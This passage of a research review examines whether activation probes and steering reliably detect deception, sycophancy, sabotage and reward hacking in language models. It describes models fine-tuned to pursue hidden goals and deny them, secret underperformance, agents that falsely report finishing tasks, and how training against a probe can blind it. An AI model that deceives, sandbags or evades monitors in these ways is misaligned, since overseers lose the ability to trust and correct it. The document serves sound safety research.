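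A probe that detects instructions would do the same, since its training examples differ only in the instruction. Changing the instruction pair changes both its wording and whatever intent it evokes, so the 70.6% is consistent with both explanations. The 2.5% comes only from training sets of factual statements, so replacing them with real deceptive conversations could have a larger effect.

On other datasets, the probe trained on the default instructions had an AUROC of 0.984 for a game where the model was explicitly told to lie, but only 0.374 for MASK questions where the model knew the answer and faced pressure to lie. Detecting either intent or instructions could produce the first result, but the second is hard to explain by either one alone. An intent detector should rank lies above honest answers, giving an AUROC above 0.5, and an instruction detector should have an AUROC near 0.5 if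 lies and honest answers follow similar pressure.

One MASK example suggests another explanation. The prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. The default probe flagged a truthful answer about software problems as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the sensitivity to compliance that von Klinski and colleagues found in other probes.

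Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on the MASK questions from 0.374 to 0.697, and a pair about concealment raised the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.518 to 0.657. Using the best pair for each of ten datasets raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but this result is inflated because they selected the pairs using the test data. When they selected the best pair on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of runs, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, so some of the differences between pairs are real.

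To test whether each probe detected its intended type, the researchers generated new examples of all 16 types. The matching probe was among the best three for eight types, compared with about three types expected by chance. They used new wording, so recognising the exact training instructions can't explain this result. But they created the new examples by telling the model to show or avoid each behaviour, so the instruction still predicted the label.

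When models were instructed to lie but answered correctly anyway, Kumar's probes gave those answers similar scores to actual lies. Probes trained on instructed deception also transferred less well to spontaneous deception. Given these findings and the MASK results, "intent" is too strong a name for what these probes have been shown to detect.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) urges similar caution about probes for users' harmful intent. At the same layer, reading the last token and taking the maximum across tokens gave nearly perpendicular directions, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts. Removing the last-token direction left the other almost intact. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that it has found a unique representation of intent.

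### Sabotage and unspoken lies

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the problem of intent by defining their target as a knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes is false. They accept three kinds of evidence of what the model believes: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model gives a different answer without the pressure to lie, or the model's training required it to learn the fact.

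Their sabotage tests, described earlier, provide good evidence that a probe can detect more than a hidden instruction, because steps where an agent had its instruction but had not yet acted on it counted as negatives. The best AUROC was 0.987 on the first collection of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena, and 0.980 on the second, BashArena. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent also found more of the sabotage than the text monitors tested alongside it.

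After each step the agent takes, the researchers add a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and insert the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn. If the agent has begun its secret task, "No" is false and the probe should give it the higher falsehood score. The difference between the two scores indicates sabotage. The agent doesn't choose either answer, so this tests whether the probe can detect a false denial, not whether the agent intended to deceive anyone.

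In these sabotage tests, the transcript itself contains evidence that the denial is false. To study lies that the visible text can't reveal, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They removed the model's written reasoning before applying the probes and made three comparisons:

| Comparison | What stays the same | AUROC |
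|---|---|---|
| Two models deny the same goal, and only one has it | The structure of the conversation | 0.995 |
| One model denies its own goal or a goal it doesn't have | The model | 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, 0.63 to 0.83 for the other three |
| One model denies a goal that is active only for enterprise customers | The model and its trained goal | 0.997 for enterprise customers, 0.75 for free users |

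The first comparison rules out wording as the explanation, but the probe could be detecting which model is responding. The second comparison rules that out, but a model may respond differently to its own goal just because its fine-tuning included that subject. Neither explanation alone accounts for both results.

The third comparison also makes familiarity with the subject a less likely explanation. The researchers trained this model to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to behave normally with free users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, its denials to them are not lies, and the probe is correct not to flag them. Someone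 who thinks the model has the goal in every context would count the unflagged denials as missed lies.

The AUROC was lowest, at 0.63, for a model trained to underperform secretly in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may also not believe, when asked, that it has the hidden goal. Adding an example of the behaviour to the conversation raised the AUROC to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but the example also puts evidence of the goal into the text, so the modified test no longer tests for an unspoken belief.

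The researchers also tested the probes on spontaneous falsehoods, using 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China sometimes repeat false official positions. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The probes were trained on other subjects, so they are unlikely to have learned a shortcut specific to these questions. But a judge model labelled the answers, and the researchers discarded those it rated neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive, which made the task easier.

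These results show that activations contain information about whether a model is knowingly saying something false, but they don't show that a single contrastive direction captures it. The simplest probe averages linear classifiers from several layers, and the most complex is a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers. On SHADE-Arena, the simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.89 and the most complex had 0.98 for the largest agent model, Kimi K3, although the gap was at most 0.05 for the other larger models. On the hidden goals, the most complex probe (median AUROC 0.908) did no better than a measure based on how likely the model was to admit to lying when asked (0.913).

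## Does steering confirm that a probe measures the trait?

The tests described so far compare a probe's scores with labels. Researchers often take a successful steering experiment as further confirmation that a direction represents the trait, but such an experiment can test three different things:

| Test | What the researcher does | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Adds the direction | The behaviour becomes more common |
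| Necessity | Removes the direction | The behaviour becomes rarer |
| Specificity | Adds or removes the direction and measures other behaviours | The other behaviours stay the same |

Removing a direction is different from subtracting it. Subtraction takes the same amount from every activation, whereas removal takes away only as much of the direction as the activation contains:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

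Here ŵ is the direction scaled to length 1. If ŵ is (1,0), removing the component along ŵ turns the activation (4,3) into (0,3). Subtracting 10ŵ turns it into (−6,3), which may be unlike any activation the model produces by itself. An experiment that reduces sycophancy by subtraction therefore shows that a push along the direction can suppress the behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on the direction.

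### Why the three tests can disagree

A model might flatter the user whenever either of two coordinates is high, and both might usually be high together. Raising one would then produce flattery, but removing it would change nothing, because the other would still trigger the behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a similar result for the language a model writes in. Adding a direction was enough to change the language, but removing it didn't completely suppress that language, probably because the model stores the information in more than one place.

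If flattery requires both coordinates to be high, removing either one prevents it, but raising only one may have no effect. A direction can also pass both the raising and removal tests without being specific to sycophancy. For example, a coordinate that controls every kind of agreement will produce sycophancy when raised and prevent it when removed, but it will also change how often the model agrees with true statements.

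A direction can be readable even if the model never uses it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an activation that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). A probe may read the first copy while later layers read the second. The probe is then perfectly accurate, but removing its direction has no effect on the model. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls representations "epiphenomenal" if they are readable but have no effect on the output.

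Steering can also work when decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 combinations of task and model, using two decoders that translate an activation straight into predicted words. In 13 combinations, steering worked although neither decoder had the right word among its top ten predictions more than 10% of the time. A trained probe might have done better than these decoders, but the result is still a reason for caution about Aamir and Bin Adil's rule of trying steering only after a direction has passed a decoding test.

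### Removing a direction

The example with two copies shows why a failed removal is hard to interpret. Jiang looked for this problem in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, so the intervention had disabled the first probe without removing the information.

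On the odd-or-even task and a similar one, removing a single direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then removed directions one after another until new probes performed at chance or 100 directions had been removed. This eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while at most 4% was lost when the same number of random directions was removed. With the single-direction test alone, the models would have seemed not to use information they depended on heavily.

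A large drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. In a task that required tracking how deeply brackets were nested, removing one direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. The model relied on that direction, but the information was also available elsewhere. In one training run on the odd-or-even task, removing 23 directions left new probes near chance, but the model still solved the task. The model may not have needed the information the probes had been reading at that layer, although linear probes can't rule out a copy stored in nonlinear form.

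An independent researcher has informally proposed a required check for probes on chat models: removing the probe's direction should reduce the behaviour. In these unreviewed experiments, every direction could steer the model, but several failed the removal test. Removing the difference-in-means direction reduced sycophancy in Llama-3, but removing a logistic regression direction didn't. For refusal of harmful requests, both directions passed in Llama-3, but only the logistic one passed in Gemma-2. In Mistral-7B, the difference in means failed, and the logistic direction failed at three of four stages of training. The researcher attributes the difference-in-means failures to confounds. They could also occur because the model holds the same information in other directions, so refitting a probe after each removal would make the check more informative.

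### A direction that suppresses honest agreement

Matthew Buchan tested specificity in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. He asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to talk like a friend and say whether it agreed with the user. On each of 25 topics, the user took one side in some trials and the opposite side in others. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably following the user. He classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, which it did on seven topics.

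The steering direction was the mean activation before disagreement minus the mean before agreement. Adding it had these effects:

| Statements | Agreement before steering | Reduction in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic topics, either side | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| Correct factual statements | 95.7% | 14.3% |

The direction isn't specific to sycophancy, because steering with it also made the model less willing to agree with facts, such as the Earth being round. A test with only false claims would not have shown this, since the model rarely agreed with those even without steering. But the direction doesn't suppress all agreement equally. The two groups started at almost the same agreement rate, and their reductions differed by 74.6 percentage points. For a random direction, tested on some of the items, the difference was 7.3 points.

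To explain the gap, Buchan compared the main directions along which the activations varied in each group. Their similarity was 0.153 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.317 for random splits of the same data, so the two kinds of agreement seemed to occupy distinct regions. But the steering direction projected almost equally onto both, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97, so it didn't point mainly towards the sycophantic region.

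Buchan suggests two ways to reconcile these findings. The same steering may affect sycophantic and factual agreement differently as the model writes its reply, perhaps because stored knowledge makes factual agreement harder to change. Alternatively, a few attention heads may represent the distinction clearly, but their signal may become diluted in the residual stream. In that case, steering those heads should affect sycophancy selectively.

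The findings may also conflict less than they seem to. Most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as tea and coffee, while the factual statements covered subjects such as vaccines and the moon landing. The distinct regions could reflect this difference in subject rather than two kinds of agreement. Random splits can't rule that out because they mix the topics.

A model can also agree with two claims about equally often but with very different levels of confidence. Suppose the log-odds of agreeing (the natural logarithm of the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of disagreeing) are 4 for a matter of taste and 14 for the shape of the Earth. The model will agree with both almost every time. Steering that lowers both log-odds by 6 reduces agreement to 12% on the matter of taste but leaves it above 99.9% on the shape of the Earth. Buchan comes close to this explanation when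 he notes that agreement with both sides may indicate how shallow the model's agreement is.

Specificity also depended on the prompt. At half the steering strength, agreement with correct statements fell by 3% when the model was talking as a friend, but from 100% to 70% under a neutral prompt. The contrast set probably matters too. Buchan derived the direction from agreement and disagreement in general, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues isolated sycophantic agreement and could steer it with little effect on agreement with true claims.

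### Steering individual attention heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared steering at different places in a model. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions about common misconceptions, then objected to the answers. Logistic probes on many components could detect when the model gave in. In Gemma, probe accuracy reached 99.6% in the residual stream and 97.3% in the feed-forward outputs, and a few attention heads also carried a strong signal.

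The researchers then steered with the directions from these probes. This is how often a correct first answer became wrong after the objection:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in feed-forward outputs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
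| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. Most of the reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If the set was that size, Llama's changed answers fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, while Gemma's fell only from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. On a second set of questions, the system prompt helped Llama about as much as steering did.

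The very accurate residual-stream probe may have detected the wording of a capitulation. Genadi and colleagues print a pair of replies in which the sycophantic one opens with an apology and the other with a polite disagreement. Some steered replies still apologised and then gave the correct answer, so an apology doesn't always come with a change of answer.

Other directions in the residual stream could still work even though the probe's direction failed. In Llama, the outputs of a layer's heads pass through a linear map and are then added to the residual stream, so adding a fixed vector to a head's output is equivalent to adding another fixed vector to the residual stream at that layer. The vectors added through the heads were more effective than those from the residual-stream probe.

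Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma with a truthfulness direction from earlier work. This raised accuracy but didn't reduce how often Gemma changed correct answers, which suggests that the sycophancy direction does more than promote true statements. To show that the effect is specific to sycophancy, they would also need to report what happens when the user's objection is right, because a model that ignored every objection would keep its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

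### Directions built without sycophancy data

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) found that some directions made for other purposes steer sycophancy nearly as well as one made to target it, which suggests that successful steering doesn't identify the model's representation of sycophancy. The study took vectors for three roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) from a published library. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as the default assistant, so it was built without sycophancy labels. The study compared these vectors with a targeted direction computed from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answer letters.

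The test questions were philosophical and offered two options, one of which matched the user's stated opinion. The score is the log-probability of that option minus the log-probability of the other, so a positive score means that the model favours the user's view:

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before steering | +1.01 | +3.00 |
| Change from the targeted direction | −0.88 | −1.97 |
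| Mean change from the three roles | −0.60 | −1.93 |
| Mean change from random directions, at the targeted direction's setting | −0.22 | −1.10 |
| Mean change from random directions, at the roles' setting | −0.15 | −0.76 |

Steering with the role directions produced 68% of the targeted direction's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, although their absolute cosine similarity with it was always below 0.17. This is possible because perpendicular directions can influence the same behaviour. If sycophancy depends on the sum of two coordinates, lowering either one by the same amount reduces it equally. Successful steering therefore doesn't single out one direction as the model's representation of the trait.

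In Qwen, the random directions produced, on average, more than half of the targeted direction's effect. Any disturbance that weakens the model's preference between the two options moves a score of 3 towards 0, which counts as less sycophancy. In Gemma, the random directions had little effect, so the evidence that the roles' particular directions mattered is stronger there.

Kelkar and colleagues chose the steering strength using sycophancy questions, so their method still needed some labelled data. A role's name also did not reliably predict the effect of steering. Steering towards a Scientist role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from that role reduced it. To check specificity, they gave Qwen eight true and eight false claims. It answered all 16 correctly when steered with the Skeptic, Judge or targeted direction, but this is a small test, and the AI reviewer that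 graded the replies was not blinded to the direction used for each one.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker compared the two uses directly in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They constructed a range of directions between the difference in means and a version corrected for variation within each class:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives almost exactly the difference in means, and a smaller λ gives a stronger correction. The researchers tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted each one's steering strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, then measured the steering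 effects.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, it steered about as well, and directions between the two steered better than either, although much of that advantage disappeared when the probe and the steering test used the same texts.

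The best direction for detecting a trait can differ from the best direction for steering it. In the earlier example with long and short texts, the trait moved activations by (2,0), but the best separating direction was (1,−1). A steering push of length 1 along (1,−1) moves the activation only 0.71 in the trait's direction, and the rest of the push changes something else. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the cosine similarity between the corrected probe and the difference in means was only 0.25 to 0.46.

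The gap changed when the researchers used the same text format for probing and steering. In Gemma, the corrected truthfulness probe then steered 30% more strongly than the difference in means, mainly because the difference in means had become much weaker. The researchers also didn't test sycophancy, but their results show that a good probe can steer weakly and a mediocre one can steer well.

### Steering and the model's ordinary behaviour

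A direction may control a behaviour under steering but contribute only modestly to it without steering. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering along a sycophancy direction lowered the mean score given by a judge model from 80.2 to 38.7.

To measure the direction's role in unsteered behaviour, they ran the same questions with an instruction to be sycophantic and with one not to be. They then copied parts of the activation from the non-sycophantic run into the sycophantic run and measured how far this reduced the model's preference for a sycophantic answer:

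| Part copied | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
|---|---|
| Only the amount along the direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except the amount along the direction | 48.5% |
| The whole activation | 80.8% |

The shares come from separate interventions, so they needn't add up to 100%. They suggest that the direction carries some of the instruction's effect, but the rest of the activation carries more.

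Refusal gave a different result. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled the connections that build up the refusal direction, then restored only the component along that direction, which recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had chosen those connections for their effect on the refusal direction, while the sycophancy test changed the whole instruction. Still, steering worked for both traits, but it didn't show how much each direction contributed to the behaviour without steering.

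### What steering adds to a validity argument

Steering is evidence that a direction can influence the model's output, rather than being only a by-product of the trait, if random directions of the same size don't have the same effect. It is weaker evidence that the probe measures the named trait, because a confound such as general agreement can also influence behaviour.

Steering tests are most useful when the trait and the confound predict different outcomes. A direction for deference should change how often the model accepts false claims from the user but not how often it affirms true ones. Baez and colleagues used steering in this way to compare two kinds of sycophancy, factual and opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the factual direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points over the range tested, while the opinion direction changed it by 11 points and less consistently.

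A probe may still measure a trait even if steering along its direction doesn't change the model's behaviour. Similarly, moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather, but the barometer still measures air pressure. Steering may fail because later layers read another copy of the information, or because the model used it before the layer where the researcher intervenes. The intervention may also be too weak, or the behaviour may already be near its maximum or minimum.

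Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals illustrates the last two problems. The mixed-fitted direction had predicted the flag's value perfectly, but adding it at up to 8.6% of the activations' typical length had no consistent effect on the model's answers to rivals. The model was already lying on every trial, so the test could detect only an increase in truthful answers. Such a result is evidence that the model doesn't use a direction only if there is a positive control, such as another direction that does change the behaviour at the same layer and strength. Even then, the result doesn't change the probe's accuracy on new examples.

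## Does a probe add anything to reading the text, and is it accurate enough to use?

A monitor has to outperform simpler methods, the simplest of which is a classifier that reads only the text. The monitor's direction doesn't have to be one that the model uses.

### The text baseline

A text baseline is a classifier trained on word counts from the same examples and labels as the probe, and tested on the same held-out examples. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. If the probe is more accurate than the baseline, it must be using something that word counts don't capture.

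*Sycophantic Anchors* makes this comparison on four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In each conversation, the user talks about a personal worry or uncertainty, then asks a school science question and suggests a wrong answer. One user, whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami, asks what happens at tectonic plate boundaries and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but switches in a sentence that mentions the tsunami.

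The study calls such a sentence a sycophantic anchor. To find anchors, the researchers had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share of correct answers before − share of correct answers after

If 16 of 20 answers are correct before the sentence and 5 of 20 after it, the importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. A logistic probe then tried to detect the anchors from the activation at each sentence's last token. These are the balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) when an anchor needed an importance of at least 0.2:

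| Model | Probe | Word counts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 points |
| Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 points |
| Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 points |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 points |

The result supports the claim that the activation contains more information than word counts do, but not the study's stronger conclusion that sycophancy in the Llama model is an internal state that the text doesn't reveal. Word counts ignore word order, and counts from a single sentence also omit the earlier conversation, which the activation reflects. A better text classifier might close much of the gap, since a fine-tuned one did much better than word counts on the same replies in Jiang and colleagues' manipulation data.

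Falcon combines attention with Mamba, a different mechanism for carrying information between tokens. The study suggests, but didn't test, that Falcon stores the signal in the Mamba part, which the probe didn't read. The study also reports 79.3% accuracy for Falcon at layer 34 in one comparison, but says elsewhere that the same layer was at chance.

### What a tie means

If a probe only ties with word counts, its accuracy is no evidence that it detects an internal state rather than the wording. A tie doesn't show that the state is absent, because the probe may have used the wrong layer or token, or the examples may have been too easy. The tie for Qwen-7B also depended on the definition of an anchor. When an anchor needed an importance of at least 0.5, the probe was ahead by 5.1 points.

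If a word-count classifier performs as well as a probe, it is the better choice for monitoring, because it needs less computation and works on models whose activations nobody outside the company can read. A probe is preferable to a large judge model that performs equally well, since the probe needs less computation. Bajwa and Poesio cite work by McKenzie and colleagues (2025) in which an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, rivalled fine-tuned language models at detecting high-stakes conversations while using up to a million times less computation.

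Two monitors with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. Suppose a probe and a text classifier each catch 74% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flag 2% of other replies. If they miss the same sycophantic replies, using both catches no more than using one. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only about 7% (0.26 × 0.26), so flagging every reply that either monitor flags would catch about 93%. It would also raise the false alarm rate to about 4%.

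A probe might also give an earlier warning, because it can produce a score before the model writes anything. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, however, probes detected little that early. They were 55% to 68% accurate on the last token of the prompt, compared with 73% to 78% at the anchor.

The comparison is fair only if the text classifier can read everything that the activations reflect. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets, a sales assistant assures a customer with an allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The system prompt makes this true in one version and false in the other, but the assistant's words are the same in both. A classifier that reads only the answer can't do better than chance, while the best probe had an AUROC of 0.992. But the system prompt states what the shirt is made of, and a text classifier could read that too, so the probe's score isn't evidence of a hidden state.

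### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose a company monitors a million conversations, of which 1% are manipulative, and its probe catches 60% of those at a false positive rate of 2%. The probe flags 6,000 of the 10,000 manipulative conversations and misses 4,000. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000, which is 19,800. Only 6,000 of the 25,800 flagged conversations, or 23%, are manipulative.

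The share of alarms that are right, called precision, depends on the base rate, which is how common the trait is:

precision = (base rate × share caught) / (base rate × share caught + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The same probe gives very different results at different base rates:

| Manipulative conversations | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60,000 | 18,000 | 77% |
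| 1% | 6,000 | 19,800 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 19,980 | 3% |

Researchers often test probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives. On such a test, this probe would have a precision of 97%. If only 1% of cases were positive, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.6% for half of its alarms to be right.

Whether a precision of 23% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the company blocks every flagged conversation, it blocks 19,800 harmless ones. If it sends them to a slower check, that check runs on only 2.6% of the traffic. Suppose the slower check confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 5,400 true and 990 false alarms, a precision of 85%. The 4,000 conversations that the probe missed never reach the slower check.

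AUROC can hide these errors because it averages the true positive rate over every false positive rate, including rates far too high to use. False positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless replies score above every manipulative reply, and the other 980 score below every one. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that allows a 1% false positive rate flags ten harmless replies and no manipulative ones. Another probe might score 60% of manipulative replies above every harmless one and do no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC is only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, but it would be a much better monitor because it can catch 60% of manipulative replies with no false alarms.

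### Detection at a 1% false positive rate

Bajwa and Poesio report how much each of their five probes catches when 1% of the negatives raise a false alarm. The sycophancy probes learned from statements about cities, translations and companies, among other subjects. The researchers tested them on new examples of the same kind and on arithmetic:

| Sycophancy probe | AUROC, same kind | Caught | AUROC, arithmetic | Caught |
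|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, last token | 0.976 | 86.2% | 0.879 | 20.0% |
| Difference in means, all tokens | 0.928 | 60.2% | 0.802 | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.975 | 85.9% | 0.847 | 5.2% |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.970 | 79.0% | 0.825 | 4.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.974 | 86.5% | 0.861 | 5.0% |

An attention probe with an AUROC of 0.861 on arithmetic examples still misses 95% of the sycophantic replies. If 1% of replies were sycophantic, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be right, compared with 47% on the kind of example it was trained on. Yet arithmetic is only a mild change from the training data, since the replies follow the same template.

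The probes may be detecting agreement rather than sycophancy. In the training data, 29% of the negatives are replies that agree with a user who is right. A probe that detected only agreement would rank sycophantic replies above the other 71% of negatives but do no better than chance against the agreeing ones, so its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.855. At a 1% false positive rate, it would flag 1 in 29 agreeing replies, and so catch only 3.4% of the sycophantic ones. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, four of the five probes perform on it much as an agreement detector would. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't check for this problem. The check would be to measure AUROC on sycophantic and genuine agreements alone.

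Probes for the other traits show the same pattern. The attention probe for high-stakes conversations caught 94.4% of new synthetic examples but only 7.3% of examples from real conversations, where its AUROC was 0.755. The five deception probes caught between 1.1% and 7.8% of role-played lies.

These percentages are also optimistic, because the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate is chosen using the test set itself. A company has to fix its threshold before it sees the conversations, and a change of writing style or system prompt can shift the scores. Low rates are also hard to measure on small test sets. The arithmetic set has 500 negatives, so only five of them determine the threshold for a 1% rate. To show with 95% confidence that a probe's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs to test about 3,000 negatives and get no false positives.

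### Deceptive reports by AI agents

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications. In one task, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own file under the original name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. A judge model compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Of the 332 runs used to test the probe, 37 contained an explicit false claim.

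The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but how much it caught depended heavily on the threshold:

| False positive rate per neutral turn | Runs with a false claim caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

With so few deceptive runs, the 18.9% detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 34%. The false positive rate is per turn, not per run. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so if errors were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs. The AUROC of 0.979 suggests that the false alarms are concentrated in fewer runs. If it compares whole runs, an honest run outscores a deceptive one in only 2.1% of pairs. Every honest run above the threshold outscores the 81% of deceptive runs below it, so at most 0.021 / 0.81, or 2.6%, of honest runs can be above the threshold.

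The false claims came from Gemini agents, but Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts. GLM's only input was the transcripts, so the probe is in effect a text classifier built from a language model. It may be a good classifier, but it can't show whether Gemini's own activations contain evidence of a lie that is missing from the transcript.

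Base rates on the benchmark also differ widely between models. When the models were under pressure, such as a conflicting order from someone in authority, the judge found deceptive reports in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. The hypothetical probe that catches 60% at a 2% false positive rate would have a precision of 91% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35% on GPT-6 Astra and 0% on Claude Opus 5, where every alarm would be false.

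### Training against a probe

Developers can also use a probe's score to change how a model behaves. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, applied a probe to a reward model, which scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers found that a probe trained on one of their datasets alone classified all agreement as sycophantic, so they added examples in which the assistant agrees with a user who is right.

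To test the penalty, they had a language model write up to 32 comments on a poem that the user claimed to like or dislike, and kept the comment with the highest reward. Under the original reward from their larger reward model, choosing from more comments made how positive the kept comment was depend more on the user's opinion, while under the new reward it depended less. GPT-4 judged how positive the comments were, so the result doesn't depend on the probe's score. The researchers chose among finished comments without training the language model, so it couldn't adapt to the probe.

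Training a model to lower a probe's score can make the probe useless without making the model less sycophantic. Suppose a sycophantic reply has the activation (3,1) and a candid one (1,1). The difference in means is (2,0), and the probe scores each reply by its dot product with that direction, which gives 6 and 2. Training that penalises high scores might make the model candid, but it might instead move the sycophantic reply's activation to (1,3) without changing its text. Both replies would then score 2, and the probe could no longer tell them apart, although a new probe built from the new difference in means, (0,2), could.

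Training against a probe can therefore make it stop tracking the trait. Earlier evidence of the probe's validity doesn't carry over to the trained model, so researchers have to measure the behaviour without the probe and then test the probe again. The training can also fail. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project, used a probe that could identify correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. When the probe's score was added to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

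### Goodfire's results

Much of the recent work on training with probes comes from Goodfire, a company that rents out interpretability tools, and the results below are its own. Its paper *Features as Rewards* reports that training a model with rewards from probes reduced hallucinations, and that the probes still worked as monitors afterwards.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) studies reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in a task to get a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Goodfire built probes by taking a difference in means from simple synthetic code examples, and reports that they caught cases missed by a language model reading the written reasoning. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. False alarms matter much less at such high base rates. Goodfire described using these probes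 to prevent reward hacking in training as ongoing research.

In November, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, published Goodfire's results on training, including an experiment on sycophancy. OLMo 3, an open model, becomes more sycophantic during a stage that trains it to prefer one reply over another, although a judge model found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training data. Fel and colleagues added a penalty for letting the sycophancy direction influence that preference:

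penalty = average of [(g · v)(h · v)]²

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1, h is the activation, and g measures how the preference changes as the activation changes. The penalty is zero when moving the activation along v doesn't change the preference, even if the activation contains sycophancy.

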